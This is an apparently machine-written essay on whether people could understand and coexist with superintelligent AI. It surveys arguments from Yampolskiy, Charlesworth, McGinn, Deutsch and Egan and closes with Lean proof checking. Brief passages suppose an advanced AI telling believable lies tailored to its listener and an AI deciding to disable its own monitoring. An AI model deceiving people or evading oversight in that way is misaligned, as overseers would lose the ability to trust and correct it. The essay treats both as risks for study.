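# Living alongside superintelligent AI in the near term, and whether people could understand it

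## What superintelligence, understanding and coexistence mean

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the word this way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and many later writers use his definition or a similar one. Such an intellect could in principle be biological, but nearly all discussion now concerns artificial intelligence (AI). The idea goes back to the first decades of computing. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote in *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence was imminent, and he compared the resulting change to the rise of human life on Earth.

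Much of the writing that followed was about whether superintelligence might end in extinction or utopia. Other questions concern the nearer period, when AI systems come to exceed people in most kinds of thinking and people are still around to deal with them. Could anyone understand such systems? How could people communicate with them, and on what terms could the two live together? People who disagree about the answers often mean different things by "superintelligence" and "understand", so both terms need to be defined first.

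### Three sizes of gap

Bostrom's definition sets a minimum but doesn't specify how far above it a superintelligence might be. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer suspects that researchers often have something more modest in mind when they talk about superintelligence, and he distinguishes what they might mean. His distinctions yield three sizes of gap between AI and people.

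The smallest belongs to a system with what Conitzer calls "special abilities". It vastly outperforms people in some fields and falls short of them in others. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are extreme examples because each has only one ability. Such a system is not a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, but it could still do enormous harm. Conitzer imagines one that rapidly deploys a lethal organism but cannot keep itself running for more than a year.

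In the middle case, AI is better than people at everything, but only somewhat. It understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study, perhaps with help from AI, or as well as people might after a few generations of working together. With a lot of effort, people could still usefully weigh in on decisions. In the case with the largest gap, AI is as far ahead of people as people are of ants. It would have options that hardly fit human concepts, a problem Conitzer explores by imagining humans who serve the wishes of ants.

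Researchers disagree about how long AI might stay in the middle range. Conitzer doubts that it would stop there, because it could do so only if nothing significant lies beyond what humans can learn, and he does not see how anyone could be confident of that. He points out that people still struggle to understand quantum mechanics intuitively, a century after physicists developed it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction, also thinks a long stop near human level is unlikely. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) cites Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But Go has fixed rules and a result that a computer can score immediately, so a program can practise continuously against itself. *From AGI to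 ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives reasons why general systems might improve more slowly. Systems that learn mainly from human writing may lack the ability to form new concepts from raw data, and any new concept about the physical world has to wait for experiments, which take as long as the chemical and biological processes involved. The study leaves open whether such obstacles would halt progress for years or only slow it.

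Genewein and colleagues also define superintelligence more demandingly than Bostrom did. Their version would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. Part of that advantage could come from speed, memory and copying rather than deeper thought. Computers run fast and hold a great deal in memory, and an operator can copy an AI system exactly, including its experience. A million copies of an excellent mathematician would outproduce the whole profession, yet a human colleague could read any single page they wrote, though not all of them. So a large gap in performance does not by itself show that anything is beyond human understanding.

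In late 2026 AI still belongs to the first of these cases, near its upper edge. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across most mental tasks, had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick (2026) defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer, and judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets that definition. In November AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math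 and science research into days* (2026) adds that people still decide what to work on and have to make sense of the results. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put 544 elementary questions to 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each. Individual people, answering once with pen and paper, got 90.8% of the original versions right, even after the researchers had removed the questions people found hard. On a single try, then, the best models already do better than a typical person at questions chosen to expose the models' weaknesses, but they are not dependable.

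### How a language model works

Most leading AI systems have a language model at their core. A language model is a neural network, which is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The network takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it has produced a whole answer, program or proof.

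Training sets the model's weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text, measures how badly it predicts each next piece, and uses an algorithm to adjust the weights to reduce the error. Later stages, called post-training, train the model to follow instructions and work through problems. Many of them use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Engineers choose the data and the scoring, but they do not write the resulting skills into the model one by one. Developers therefore have every number in their model but, in most cases, do not know what those numbers do together.

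When a model runs, its input passes through a series of layers, each of which turns lists of numbers into new lists, called activations. After training, the weights stay the same from one question to the next, but the activations change with every word, so a researcher who wants to know what a model is computing at a given moment has to look at the activations. Interpretability is research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained model. Many models also write a chain of thought, the text in which they reason before giving a final answer. Anyone can read that text, but it may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

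### What there is to understand, and how well

"Understanding an AI system" can refer to at least four things: what the system knows, why it reached a particular decision, how its machinery works, and what it aims at. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) describes a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about each applicant. A banker might want to learn what the network knows, which is the pattern it has picked up about who should get a loan. A refused applicant wants to know why it refused her, and Yampolskiy sees a dilemma in explaining that. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and their weights would be accurate but useless to her, while one that named only the two most important would be clear but partly false, since the other 98 also counted and could have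 changed the result. An engineer who has to repair the network wants to know how its machinery works in general. A regulator might ask what it aims at, such as loans that borrowers repay or merely decisions that resemble those of past loan officers.

A person can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. Colleagues often understand each other's aims fairly well without knowing how neurons work. With AI, people in one sense have the whole mechanism, and Genewein and colleagues call possession of the full code perhaps the most distinctive characteristic of artificial intelligence. But Yampolskiy observes that an engineer could convert any neural network into a huge tree of "if" statements that people could read and still not understand. Aims matter most to the field of alignment, which tries to make an AI system's aims and behavior fit what people want from it.

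Understanding also comes in degrees. Yampolskiy's paper gives the example of a chess program that explains why it gave up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. A spectator who merely expects the program to win can predict its behaviour. A spectator who works through every possible reply and finds that each ends in mate has checked that the program's answer is correct, but may not grasp why. A fairly simple program could do the same check. A stronger player can follow the explanation, seeing how the sacrifice draws the king out of shelter and what each later move contributes. A player who can find a similar sacrifice in another position, without the program's help, can extend the idea.

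A person can follow a false explanation, so each of these grades does not always include the ones below it. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could tailor believable lies to the listener's mental capacity. Feeling that one has followed an explanation is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless somebody also checks the explanation. The ability to extend an idea is much harder to fake, because the person has to succeed in cases the explanation didn't cover.

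### Predicting a stronger player

Even prediction, which looks like a modest grade of understanding, becomes puzzling when the system is better than the person predicting it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, described the puzzle in his post *Belief in Intelligence*. Suppose Garry Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster. A weak player trying to guess either man's next move can only guess the best move she can find herself, so in any given position she makes the same guess for both. The puzzle is what she believes, then, when she believes that Kasparov is the stronger player.

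Her belief concerns how the game will end. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, develops the point. It is named after Vinge, who once tried to write a story similar to a sequel he had in mind about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The entry applies the same idea to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they had to give up foreseeing its moves in order to build it. They still knew that it would try to win, and they could expect it to beat most opponents.

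A thought experiment in the entry shows that these are two separate beliefs. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move. If there are 20 moves and she has no idea which it will make, she can give each 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the same probabilities. She therefore has the same expectations about each move from both players, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she concludes that the move is probably better than she realized, whereas if RandomBlue makes one, she concludes that it picked a bad move by chance. Her probabilities for single moves don't capture this difference, because she lacks the computing power to work out where all the possible sequences of moves lead.

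*Vinge's Principle*, a companion entry on the explanatory website Arbital, includes the objection that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by doing all its calculations with pencil and paper. This is true but doesn't help much, because the person would be running Deep Blue very slowly. The machine examined some 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its play. She could also finish without learning anything about chess.

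The argument has limits. In a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, people already know the best moves, so no machine can surprise them by playing better. A more serious limit is that confidence about the outcome depends on knowing the aim. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its aim into it, but the developers of a language model train it towards an aim and then have to infer what it has acquired. That makes it much riskier to say "we cannot foresee its actions, but we know where they will lead". The LessWrong entry allows for some inference without knowledge of aims. In its example, someone who came across a huge alien machine could recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity, and infer clever builders, without knowing what the electricity was for. She still would not know whether its purpose was good or bad for her. Arbital adds that whoever approves the design of a successor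 smarter than itself must do so without knowing exactly what the successor will do, and the same is true of developers who release a model that outperforms them.

People may fail to predict an action and still understand it afterwards. Once Deep Blue has played a surprising move, amateurs can verify the checkmates it leads to, and grandmasters can study it at leisure and perhaps use the idea in their own games.

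### Opaque, incomprehensible, and understood by somebody else

A system is opaque if nobody understands it now, though better tools or more work might change that. It is incomprehensible if no human could understand it, whatever the tools, time or help. If someone eventually explains a system, that shows it was only opaque. Repeated failures to explain it could happen in either case, so a claim that it is incomprehensible needs an argument about human limits.

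Yampolskiy offers such arguments, using a strict standard. He counts a system's decision as incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of it. Much of ordinary life might be incomprehensible by that standard. Most people cannot explain how they recognise a face, as he notes, and a doctor can know why a drug works without tracking every molecule of it. People usually want an explanation to be accurate enough that they can check a result, follow the reasons for it and use those reasons to do something new. An AI system could meet this looser standard even if it failed Yampolskiy's.

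It also matters who does the understanding. Yampolskiy remarks that one person may comprehend an explanation that another completely misunderstands, and that almost nobody understands most of the technology they use. An airline passenger can predict that her plane will reach Lisbon, though she couldn't check a single weld. Her trust is reasonable because designers, maintenance crews and accident investigators can check the plane, even though none of them understands all of it. The understanding belongs to a community whose members each grasp a part, can examine one another's work and can train their successors. Conitzer's middle case, in which several generations together reach what no individual could, depends on such a community.

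Someone who relies on an opaque AI system may feel just like that passenger, and both go by a record of past performance. If the aircraft starts to behave oddly, some people can find out why, but no one can do that for a system nobody understands. Its users have only the record, which covers only conditions like those in which it was compiled.

### Coexistence and the near term

Coexistence is more usefully defined as an arrangement between people and AI systems than as merely existing at the same time. The arrangement can be described by who decides, who can check, and who can withdraw. Deciding means setting the goals or making the choices along the way, and different parties may do each. Checking requires both access to the work and the ability to judge it. Withdrawing means stopping or leaving with consequences one can bear. An airline passenger, for example, picks her destination and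 leaves the other decisions to the crew. Inspectors check on her behalf, and she can withdraw until the doors close.

In one test, Mollick told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a service that would tell equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments were planning, and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Then it asked whether it could start sending the governments requests for public records. Mollick stopped the launch there and settled for a demonstration. The model had decided nearly everything except the goal. Mollick could check the plan because he is a professor of entrepreneurship, and he thought it was as good as an impressive end-of-semester project by a team of MBA students. He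 could also withdraw easily because no customer depended on the service yet. Withdrawing would have been harder after five years, with several hundred customers.

As that case suggests, the answers can change gradually without anyone choosing it. People who come to rely on a system find it harder to leave, and as a system improves, the people who used to check it may no longer be able to. The same questions apply to the AI system, including whether it may refuse a task or end an arrangement.

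The "near term" runs from the point at which AI surpasses people in many fields until a long-run outcome is settled. It is defined by these conditions rather than by dates because the transition may not be sharp, and it could last two years or fifty. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) declines to define AGI and superintelligence precisely. He allows that there may never be a specific moment when someone "launches" superintelligence, since advances and deployments could spread gradually through the economy. The publisher's description of Mollick's *Co-Existence* (2026) refers to "in-between years", when machines are sometimes smarter than people and sometimes not.

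If Genewein and colleagues are right that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, those years have begun. How they continue depends on which side is right about the middle range. If MIRI is right that AI will not stay near human level for long, people may have little time to work out an arrangement before AI far surpasses them. If the need for new concepts and experiments proves to be a real obstacle, people could spend decades with machines that are brilliant in some fields and unreliable in others, and the communities that study those machines would have a chance to keep up.

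## Whether some minds are beyond human understanding in principle

Communities that study AI can keep up with it only if it is hard to understand rather than impossible. Some authors think a superintelligence would make decisions that no human could ever understand. Their opponents reply that people passed the only threshold that matters when they learned to reason abstractly and write things down, and that a superintelligence would differ from them only in speed and memory. Both sides say they are arguing about what is possible in principle, and both appeal to the theory of what computers can and cannot do.

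### The argument from accuracy

Yampolskiy makes the most direct case for incomprehensibility. He pairs his strict definition of an incomprehensible decision with a second term, and calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Unexplainability limits what the AI can offer, while incomprehensibility limits what people can take in. His main argument runs roughly like this:

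1. A superintelligence bases some of its decisions on an enormous number of factors, perhaps billions, each of which contributes to the result.
2. An explanation that leaves any of them out is not fully accurate.
3. An explanation that includes them all is just a copy of the model, which no person can take in.
4. So no explanation of those decisions is both fully accurate and comprehensible.

The mortgage network with its hundred facts about each applicant is a small version of this. To make the argument general, Yampolskiy uses data compression to explain why no summary, however clever, could keep all the relevant information. Anyone could write out a decision, along with the model and data behind it, as a string of binary digits. A lossless compression program shortens a string so that the user can recover the original exactly. But there are 2^N strings of length N and only 2^N − 1 shorter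 ones, so no program can give every string its own shorter version. Fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more. Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no shorter explanation that keeps everything. An AI could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but it would then sometimes have to pass over the best one, which he thinks could also be unsafe.

The counting is correct, but it covers all possible strings, nearly all of which are noise. A neural network can learn only because its data contain patterns, so its decisions are not a random sample of strings. Even a superintelligence could not summarise a string that has no shorter description, and Yampolskiy accepts that the problem remains when another AI asks for the explanation. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that this limit is specific to humans.

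It also treats an explanation as a compressed copy of whatever produced the decision. Yampolskiy's own chess example suggests that the reason a decision is correct can be short even when a full account of how the program found it would be very long. A program that shows how its queen sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves has fully explained why the move is right, without listing its weights or the millions of positions it rejected.

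Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. In any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list, some true statements about whole numbers have no proof. He maps decisions onto mathematical conjectures and explanations onto proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. He grants that the mapping need not preserve what the decisions are about. But if an AI reached its decision by a calculation that finished, the record of that calculation is a finite proof that this program, given this input, produces this output. Gödel's theorem doesn't affect facts of that kind. The claim that the decision was the best one might lack a proof, but then an AI working from the same axioms couldn't prove it either.

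The rest of his case concerns degree. He writes that nobody has ever tested above an IQ of 250, so a concept that required more would be out of reach. This argument is weak because IQ scores rank people against each other, and no one knows how to determine the IQ a concept requires. His argument about memory is stronger. People can hold about seven items in mind at once, and he imagines a machine that holds a trillion. He compares the two to different classes of abstract machine. For instance, a machine with a small fixed memory cannot check whether brackets match in expressions with arbitrarily deep nesting, while a machine with an unlimited stack can. But he then concedes that people do belong in the same class as a superintelligence "theoretically, given infinite time", and his opponents claim little more than that.

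### What Charlesworth's theorem proves

Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by Arthur Charlesworth, a computer scientist at the University of Richmond. The theorem proves something narrower than its name suggests, although it looks like the rigorous result about the limits of comprehension that the case needs.

The theorem is about halting problems, which involve working out whether a particular program will eventually stop or run for ever. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how much this covers. A program of fewer than two dozen lines can search for whole numbers that violate it and stop if it finds any. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to show that this program never stops. Charlesworth imagines a game in which two players receive the same program and each decides whether it halts.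 A player can win by being right when the other is wrong, or by being right, proving it, and proving that the opponent will not give the right answer.

Suppose one player is a piece of software, S, and the other is a person who knows S thoroughly. She can beat S with a program that Charlesworth calls CheckMate. CheckMate runs a copy of S to find out whether CheckMate itself will halt, and then does the opposite of what the copy predicts. If the copy outputs "halts", CheckMate loops for ever, and if it outputs "does not halt", CheckMate stops, so either answer is wrong. If the copy never outputs an answer, CheckMate waits for ever, so "does not halt" is correct, but S never outputs it. A person who can prove which of these happens can give the right answer and prove that S will not.

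The theorem makes this rigorous. Take any agent A and any software S that makes decisions about whether programs halt. Suppose A can prove certain facts about S's answers, which Charlesworth calls correctness-related properties. Then A can also prove that S is not its equal at solving halting problems, because A correctly settles at least one that S does not. The agent can be a person, a group, a computer or a mixture, and it may make mistakes. This is an advance on attempts to apply Gödel's theorem to the mind. Charlesworth (2019) explains in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* that those attempts work only if people never contradict themselves and reason solely by formal rules. In a standard formal system, a single contradiction is enough to prove every statement, including 0 = 1, but people often contradict themselves without going on to accept every statement.

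Charlesworth is mainly interested in self-knowledge. If S is an accurate simulation of A, it has A's capability, so A cannot fully deduce S's correctness-related properties. The same argument applies to a superintelligence treated as a fixed program. If it correctly answers every halting problem that people can settle with a proof, then people cannot fully and correctly deduce its correctness-related properties.

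The deduction's standard is whether people can settle the correctness of a program's answers, so failing it does not show that they cannot follow how the program works. To meet it, the agent must be able to prove, for every possible program, whether S makes a mistake about it. Charlesworth describes a hopeless player that answers "halts" every time. A child could understand that player completely. But to prove, for every program, whether "halts" is the right answer, a person would have to solve every halting problem, which no one can do from a fixed list of axioms that a computer could generate. By contrast, vast and baffling software could meet the standard if someone had proved that it never gives a wrong answer.

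An earlier version of the theorem used the word "understand", which Charlesworth removed for clarity. To apply the theorem, which is about deduction, to understanding, he needs an assumption he calls Knuth's Thesis, after the computer scientist Donald Knuth. It holds that fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires, among other things, the ability to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. Charlesworth takes no position on whether the thesis is true. Even with the thesis, the theorem rules out only complete deductive mastery of a mind as capable as one's own, and this limit applies to a superintelligence studying itself as much as to people. It does not prevent anyone from understanding a great deal about such a mind.

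### Concepts a mind cannot form

Most talk of incomprehensible minds draws on an intuition about animals that neither compression nor halting problems quite capture. A monkey can't understand electrons, however short the explanation, because it can't form the concept. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls this cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property, but this doesn't make the property any less real.

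McGinn illustrates the idea with an imaginary mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as the philosopher David Hume thought human minds do. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom, so it could never explain anything that depends on atoms. It could still notice that there was something to explain, and if curious, it would find the physical world permanently baffling. McGinn argues that human minds are not built like that, but that they must work on some principles, and nothing guarantees that those principles let people solve every problem they can recognise. He thinks people cannot grasp whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, though he admits that the long failure to solve that problem is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

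McGinn's argument extends easily to AI, though he wasn't writing about it. If human minds are closed to some concepts, a differently built mind might have those concepts and base decisions on them. People would then see that the decisions worked but never grasp why, much as the imaginary mind would see water boil without understanding the cause.

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) reply that McGinn confuses two senses of "understand": having a true and coherent theory of something, and finding a theory intuitive. Either can occur without the other. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, makes intuitive sense but is false. Quantum mechanics describes particles very accurately, but almost nobody can picture a particle that is in two places at once. They argue that McGinn has shown at most that the solution to a problem might never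 feel right, which doesn't stop scientists from finding it. They also doubt that it would feel wrong forever, since the claims that the Earth moves and that solid objects are mostly empty space once seemed equally absurd.

This weakens McGinn's argument, though Vlerick and Boudry say they have not shown the human mind to be open to everything. Quantum mechanics is also a favourable example, because physicists can do much more with it than write down the equations. They know which features of a problem matter, and they have used the theory to predict new effects and design transistors. On the grades of understanding that run from predicting a result to extending an idea, they are near the top, even if they find the theory counterintuitive. An AI might produce a theory that people could only write down and calculate with, which would be a much harder case.

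In his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson argued that a wholly untranslatable conceptual scheme makes no sense. To credit a creature with thoughts about the world, he argued, we need evidence that its noises or marks mean something. We can get that evidence only by interpreting them, which means working out what conditions in the world would make its sentences true. To start matching sentences to conditions, we have to assume that the creature is right about most things by our own lights. If translation fails completely, then on his view we have no evidence that the creature has a language at all.

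The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whose realism McGinn shares, answered by imagining a world in which everyone has a permanent mental age of nine. These people could not translate a physicist's account of relativity, and on Davidson's reasoning they might deny that it meant anything, but they would be wrong. Adults could be just as unable to understand some higher kind of mind. A machine's success would also be evidence that something in it corresponded to the world, so if it kept curing diseases by methods that looked like static, doctors would have good reason to think the static meant something.

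A defender of Davidson can fairly point out that the doctors recognise a cure in their own terms, so they have translated part of what the machine is doing. This defence is limited, because Davidson's conclusion concerns total failure of translation, and he allowed that local failures make sense against a background that both parties share. A language model trained on human writing shares a great deal of background with its readers. The case for incomprehensibility needs only a few concepts without a human counterpart, in places where they matter. Some researchers think such concepts must exist because a model can form more concepts than human language can name, but experiments are needed to find out what a given model's activations represent.

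### Patience and a very large notebook

Most people who deny that some minds are beyond human understanding rely on the idea of a universal computer. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), by the philosopher Russell Blackford, the science-fiction writer Greg Egan says his 1988 Amiga could do any calculation that his 2008 iMac could, apart from responding to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that minds are broadly similar. Once a creature has mastered abstract reasoning, others may think faster or know more, but they use the same basic tools. If billion-year-old aliens arrived, Egan believes people could understand whatever they had to say "given enough patience, and a very large notebook". Blackford (2010), in *Aurealis interview 2009*, quotes him as adding that "advanced" ideas in science mostly involve fairly simple manipulation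 of things unfamiliar to outsiders. He compared them to card games, whose rules can be more complicated.

The physicist David Deutsch goes further in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he claims that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. He considers the suggestion that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee, and replies that if brains lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If brains lack something that automation could not supply, then people could never explain part of the world, and Deutsch regards that idea as little better than an appeal to the supernatural. According to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, an AI with general intelligence would also be a universal explainer. The notes to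 the Christian Transhumanist Association's podcast interview *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach* conclude that there is no categorical difference between people and a superintelligent AI.

In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a message to a mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argues from the sciences of mind, which already have concepts for sorting the minds of humans, animals and computers. If a superintelligence were to people as people are to ants, those concepts would miss everything important about it, which he finds hard to believe. He thinks that enough people with enough time could understand "just about anything important". He argues only that such a mind is unlikely, which leaves it possible. Physicists in 1890 also had many useful concepts but lacked the ones they needed to understand the atom.

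The mathematics behind Egan's position comes from Alan Turing. In 1936 Turing analysed what a human clerk does when she calculates with pencil and squared paper, and he designed an abstract machine that does the same. He showed that one such machine, the universal machine, can imitate any other if it has a description of that machine and enough paper. According to the Church–Turing thesis, these machines can carry out every step-by-step procedure that a person could follow. A person can also follow the universal machine's rules herself, and since today's AI systems are computer programs, she could in principle run any of them by hand. She would need the notebook to do this, because without paper she has only the small fixed memory that Yampolskiy describes.

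The argument is sound up to this point, but the conclusion that people could *understand* any of these systems also requires the premise that a person can come to understand anything she can carry out.

### Calculating one word by hand

A worked example helps show what is wrong with that premise. Suppose a language model has 100 billion weights, or parameters, and uses all of them at every step. To produce one token, which is a word or piece of a word, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or about 2 × 10^11 operations. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so a person who did one operation a second, without sleeping or making a mistake, would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token and more than six million years to produce an answer of a thousand tokens. Writing down the parameters alone, at 50 to a page, would fill two billion pages.

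None of this refutes the claim that she could run the model in principle. Universality is about which calculations are possible, not how long they take, and 6,000 years is finite. If a billion people could divide the work perfectly, each would do 200 operations, and they would have the token in a little over three minutes.

But if the billion people produce the token "Lisbon", none of them will know why, because each has only multiplied and added some numbers. A single immortal clerk who did all the arithmetic wouldn't know either, just as a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations without learning any chess. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Deutsch says that in kindergarten he could have learned the symbol manipulations of logic, and so could have performed any computation, but would have had no idea why he was doing it. If carrying out a computation were enough to understand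 it, the developers who run these models on their own computers would already understand them.

The example therefore undermines the inference that someone who can carry out a computation can understand it, and would do so even if the arithmetic took only an afternoon. The 6,000 years matter in practice because Egan made an exception for responding to events in real time, which people who live alongside AI often have to do.

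Egan and Deutsch could fairly answer that they never equated understanding with calculation. Deutsch's claim is about creating explanations. In his view, people understand something by finding ideas that account for it, and the universality of computation shows only that the brain's hardware is no obstacle. The hand calculation doesn't refute that claim, but it does mean that Turing's result no longer supports it. A commenter on the Egan interview notes that two chess programs on the same hardware can differ enormously in strength because the programs differ. The question, which McGinn had already raised, is therefore whether human ways of forming ideas can reach every good explanation. The best evidence for Deutsch is historical. People went from counting sheep to quantum field theory with essentially the same brains, which is hard to reconcile with a low limit on human understanding but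 doesn't rule out a high one.

The example also doesn't show that the model is incomprehensible. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, each of which collides with others billions of times a second. Nobody could calculate one second of those collisions by hand before the Sun burned out. Yet a school pupil can understand that air in a sealed bottle pushes harder on the walls as it warms because its molecules move faster, hitting the walls harder and more often.

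### Whether an approximate explanation is enough

Yampolskiy would object that the pupil's account is not 100% accurate, and he would be right, because it doesn't describe any particular molecule. But hardly anything in science meets his standard. Astronomers explain the orbits of planets by treating each planet as a point, and engineers design bridges as if steel were continuous. If such explanations don't count as understanding, then people don't understand gases, planets or bridges either, and their inability to understand a superintelligence would not set it apart.

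Physicists count these approximations as understanding because they know roughly how large the errors are and where they become serious. The gas law holds well for air at room temperature and fails near the point where a gas turns to liquid. The two-factor explanation that the bank gives a refused applicant comes with no such information about its errors. An approximate explanation of an AI system deserves trust to the extent that somebody can say how often and in what circumstances it fails.

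For some purposes, even a small error rate is too high. Suppose engineers have an account of an AI system that correctly describes 999,999 of every million decisions. They understand the system at least as well as meteorologists understand tomorrow's weather. But if the remaining decision is to disable its own monitoring, they have failed to understand the part they most needed to. Yampolskiy's demand for complete accuracy is unreasonable as a definition of understanding, but he is right to worry about what a simplification leaves out.

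### What logic settles and what it leaves open

Logic settles a few points. Some strings have no shorter description, so some conceivable decisions have no summary that keeps everything. No agent can completely deduce the correctness of software that matches its own ability to solve halting problems. A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computation that an AI can. The first two points are limits on every mind, including a superintelligence, and none of the three puts a barrier between humans in particular and more capable minds. McGinn's closure would be such a barrier, but he presents it as a possibility that nobody can rule out, and his argument for an actual case is about consciousness.

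The rest depends on quantities that people could measure at least roughly, such as time. If an idea took 300 years of study to grasp, no individual would live long enough to grasp it, even though doing so would be logically possible. A community might grasp it if each generation could teach the next what it had learned in less time than it had taken to learn it.

A notebook extends memory less than Egan suggests. Another reader of his interview objected that understanding requires holding many related things in mind at once, and a notebook holds them only on paper. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, but one item can contain many facts. A chess master sees a castled king and its pawns as one unit, and a physicist can represent the behaviour of a whole field with one symbol. How much someone can hold in mind depends on how well the material groups into such units, which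 depends on whether it has a structure that people can find.

Compressibility is therefore the most important of the three, and the hardest to measure. One good explanation is enough to show that a system has a short description people can use. Showing that it has none is harder, because no general procedure can find the shortest description of a string, and a failed search may have stopped too early. Chess provides a small example. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and some forced wins take hundreds of moves. Grandmasters can replay them and check that they end in mate, but for long stretches they can't explain what the moves are for. Nobody knows whether those endgames follow a pattern that people haven't noticed or have no pattern at all.

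## Machine proofs that were checked before anyone understood them

In November 2026 mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in their subject. They soon knew that it was correct, but nobody could explain all of it, including the man who had released it. They were in much the same position as grandmasters replaying a computer's endgame. Mathematics is the clearest case of checking a result without understanding it, because a computer can do the checking.

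### How a program checks a proof

Mathematicians normally write proofs for other experts, who fill in the small steps themselves. A formal proof includes every step, written in a language so precise that a small program can check each one against a fixed set of logical rules. Most of the events of 2026 relied on Lean, a proof assistant whose users have spent years building Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

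As Aryal explains in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), Lean works in two stages. An example is the theorem that for whole numbers a, b and c, if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. To prove it, an author would type two commands, one to derive a ≤ c and one to get from there to a ≤ c + 1. Lean turns these commands into a proof term, a complete derivation in which every step cites a rule or an earlier theorem. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, then checks the term. It doesn't process the commands, so the check is the same whether a person or an AI typed them.

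If the kernel accepts the term, the theorem follows from the axioms used in the proof, which Lean can list. Anyone relying on the result still has to trust those axioms and the kernel. But programmers have independently written other kernels in several languages, and a false proof would pass all of them only if each had a bug that let it through.

A proof checker's kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind. The Riemann hypothesis was nearly an example of this problem. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(s), which is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when s is large enough. Mathematicians extend the function to every complex number except s = 1, where it becomes infinite. The hypothesis is that ζ(s) equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is ½. This matters because the zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.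 There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a smooth formula that uses no information about individual primes misses that total by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much beyond the square root of the number one is counting up to, however far one counts.

Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's zeta function has one even at s = 1, though nobody chose it deliberately. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts how the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis depended on this value. If it had been 0, s = 1 would have counted as a zero in the wrong place, making the formal statement false for a reason unrelated to primes, and every kernel would have accepted a short disproof. The value turned out to be about −0.98, and the current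 statement explicitly excludes s = 1.
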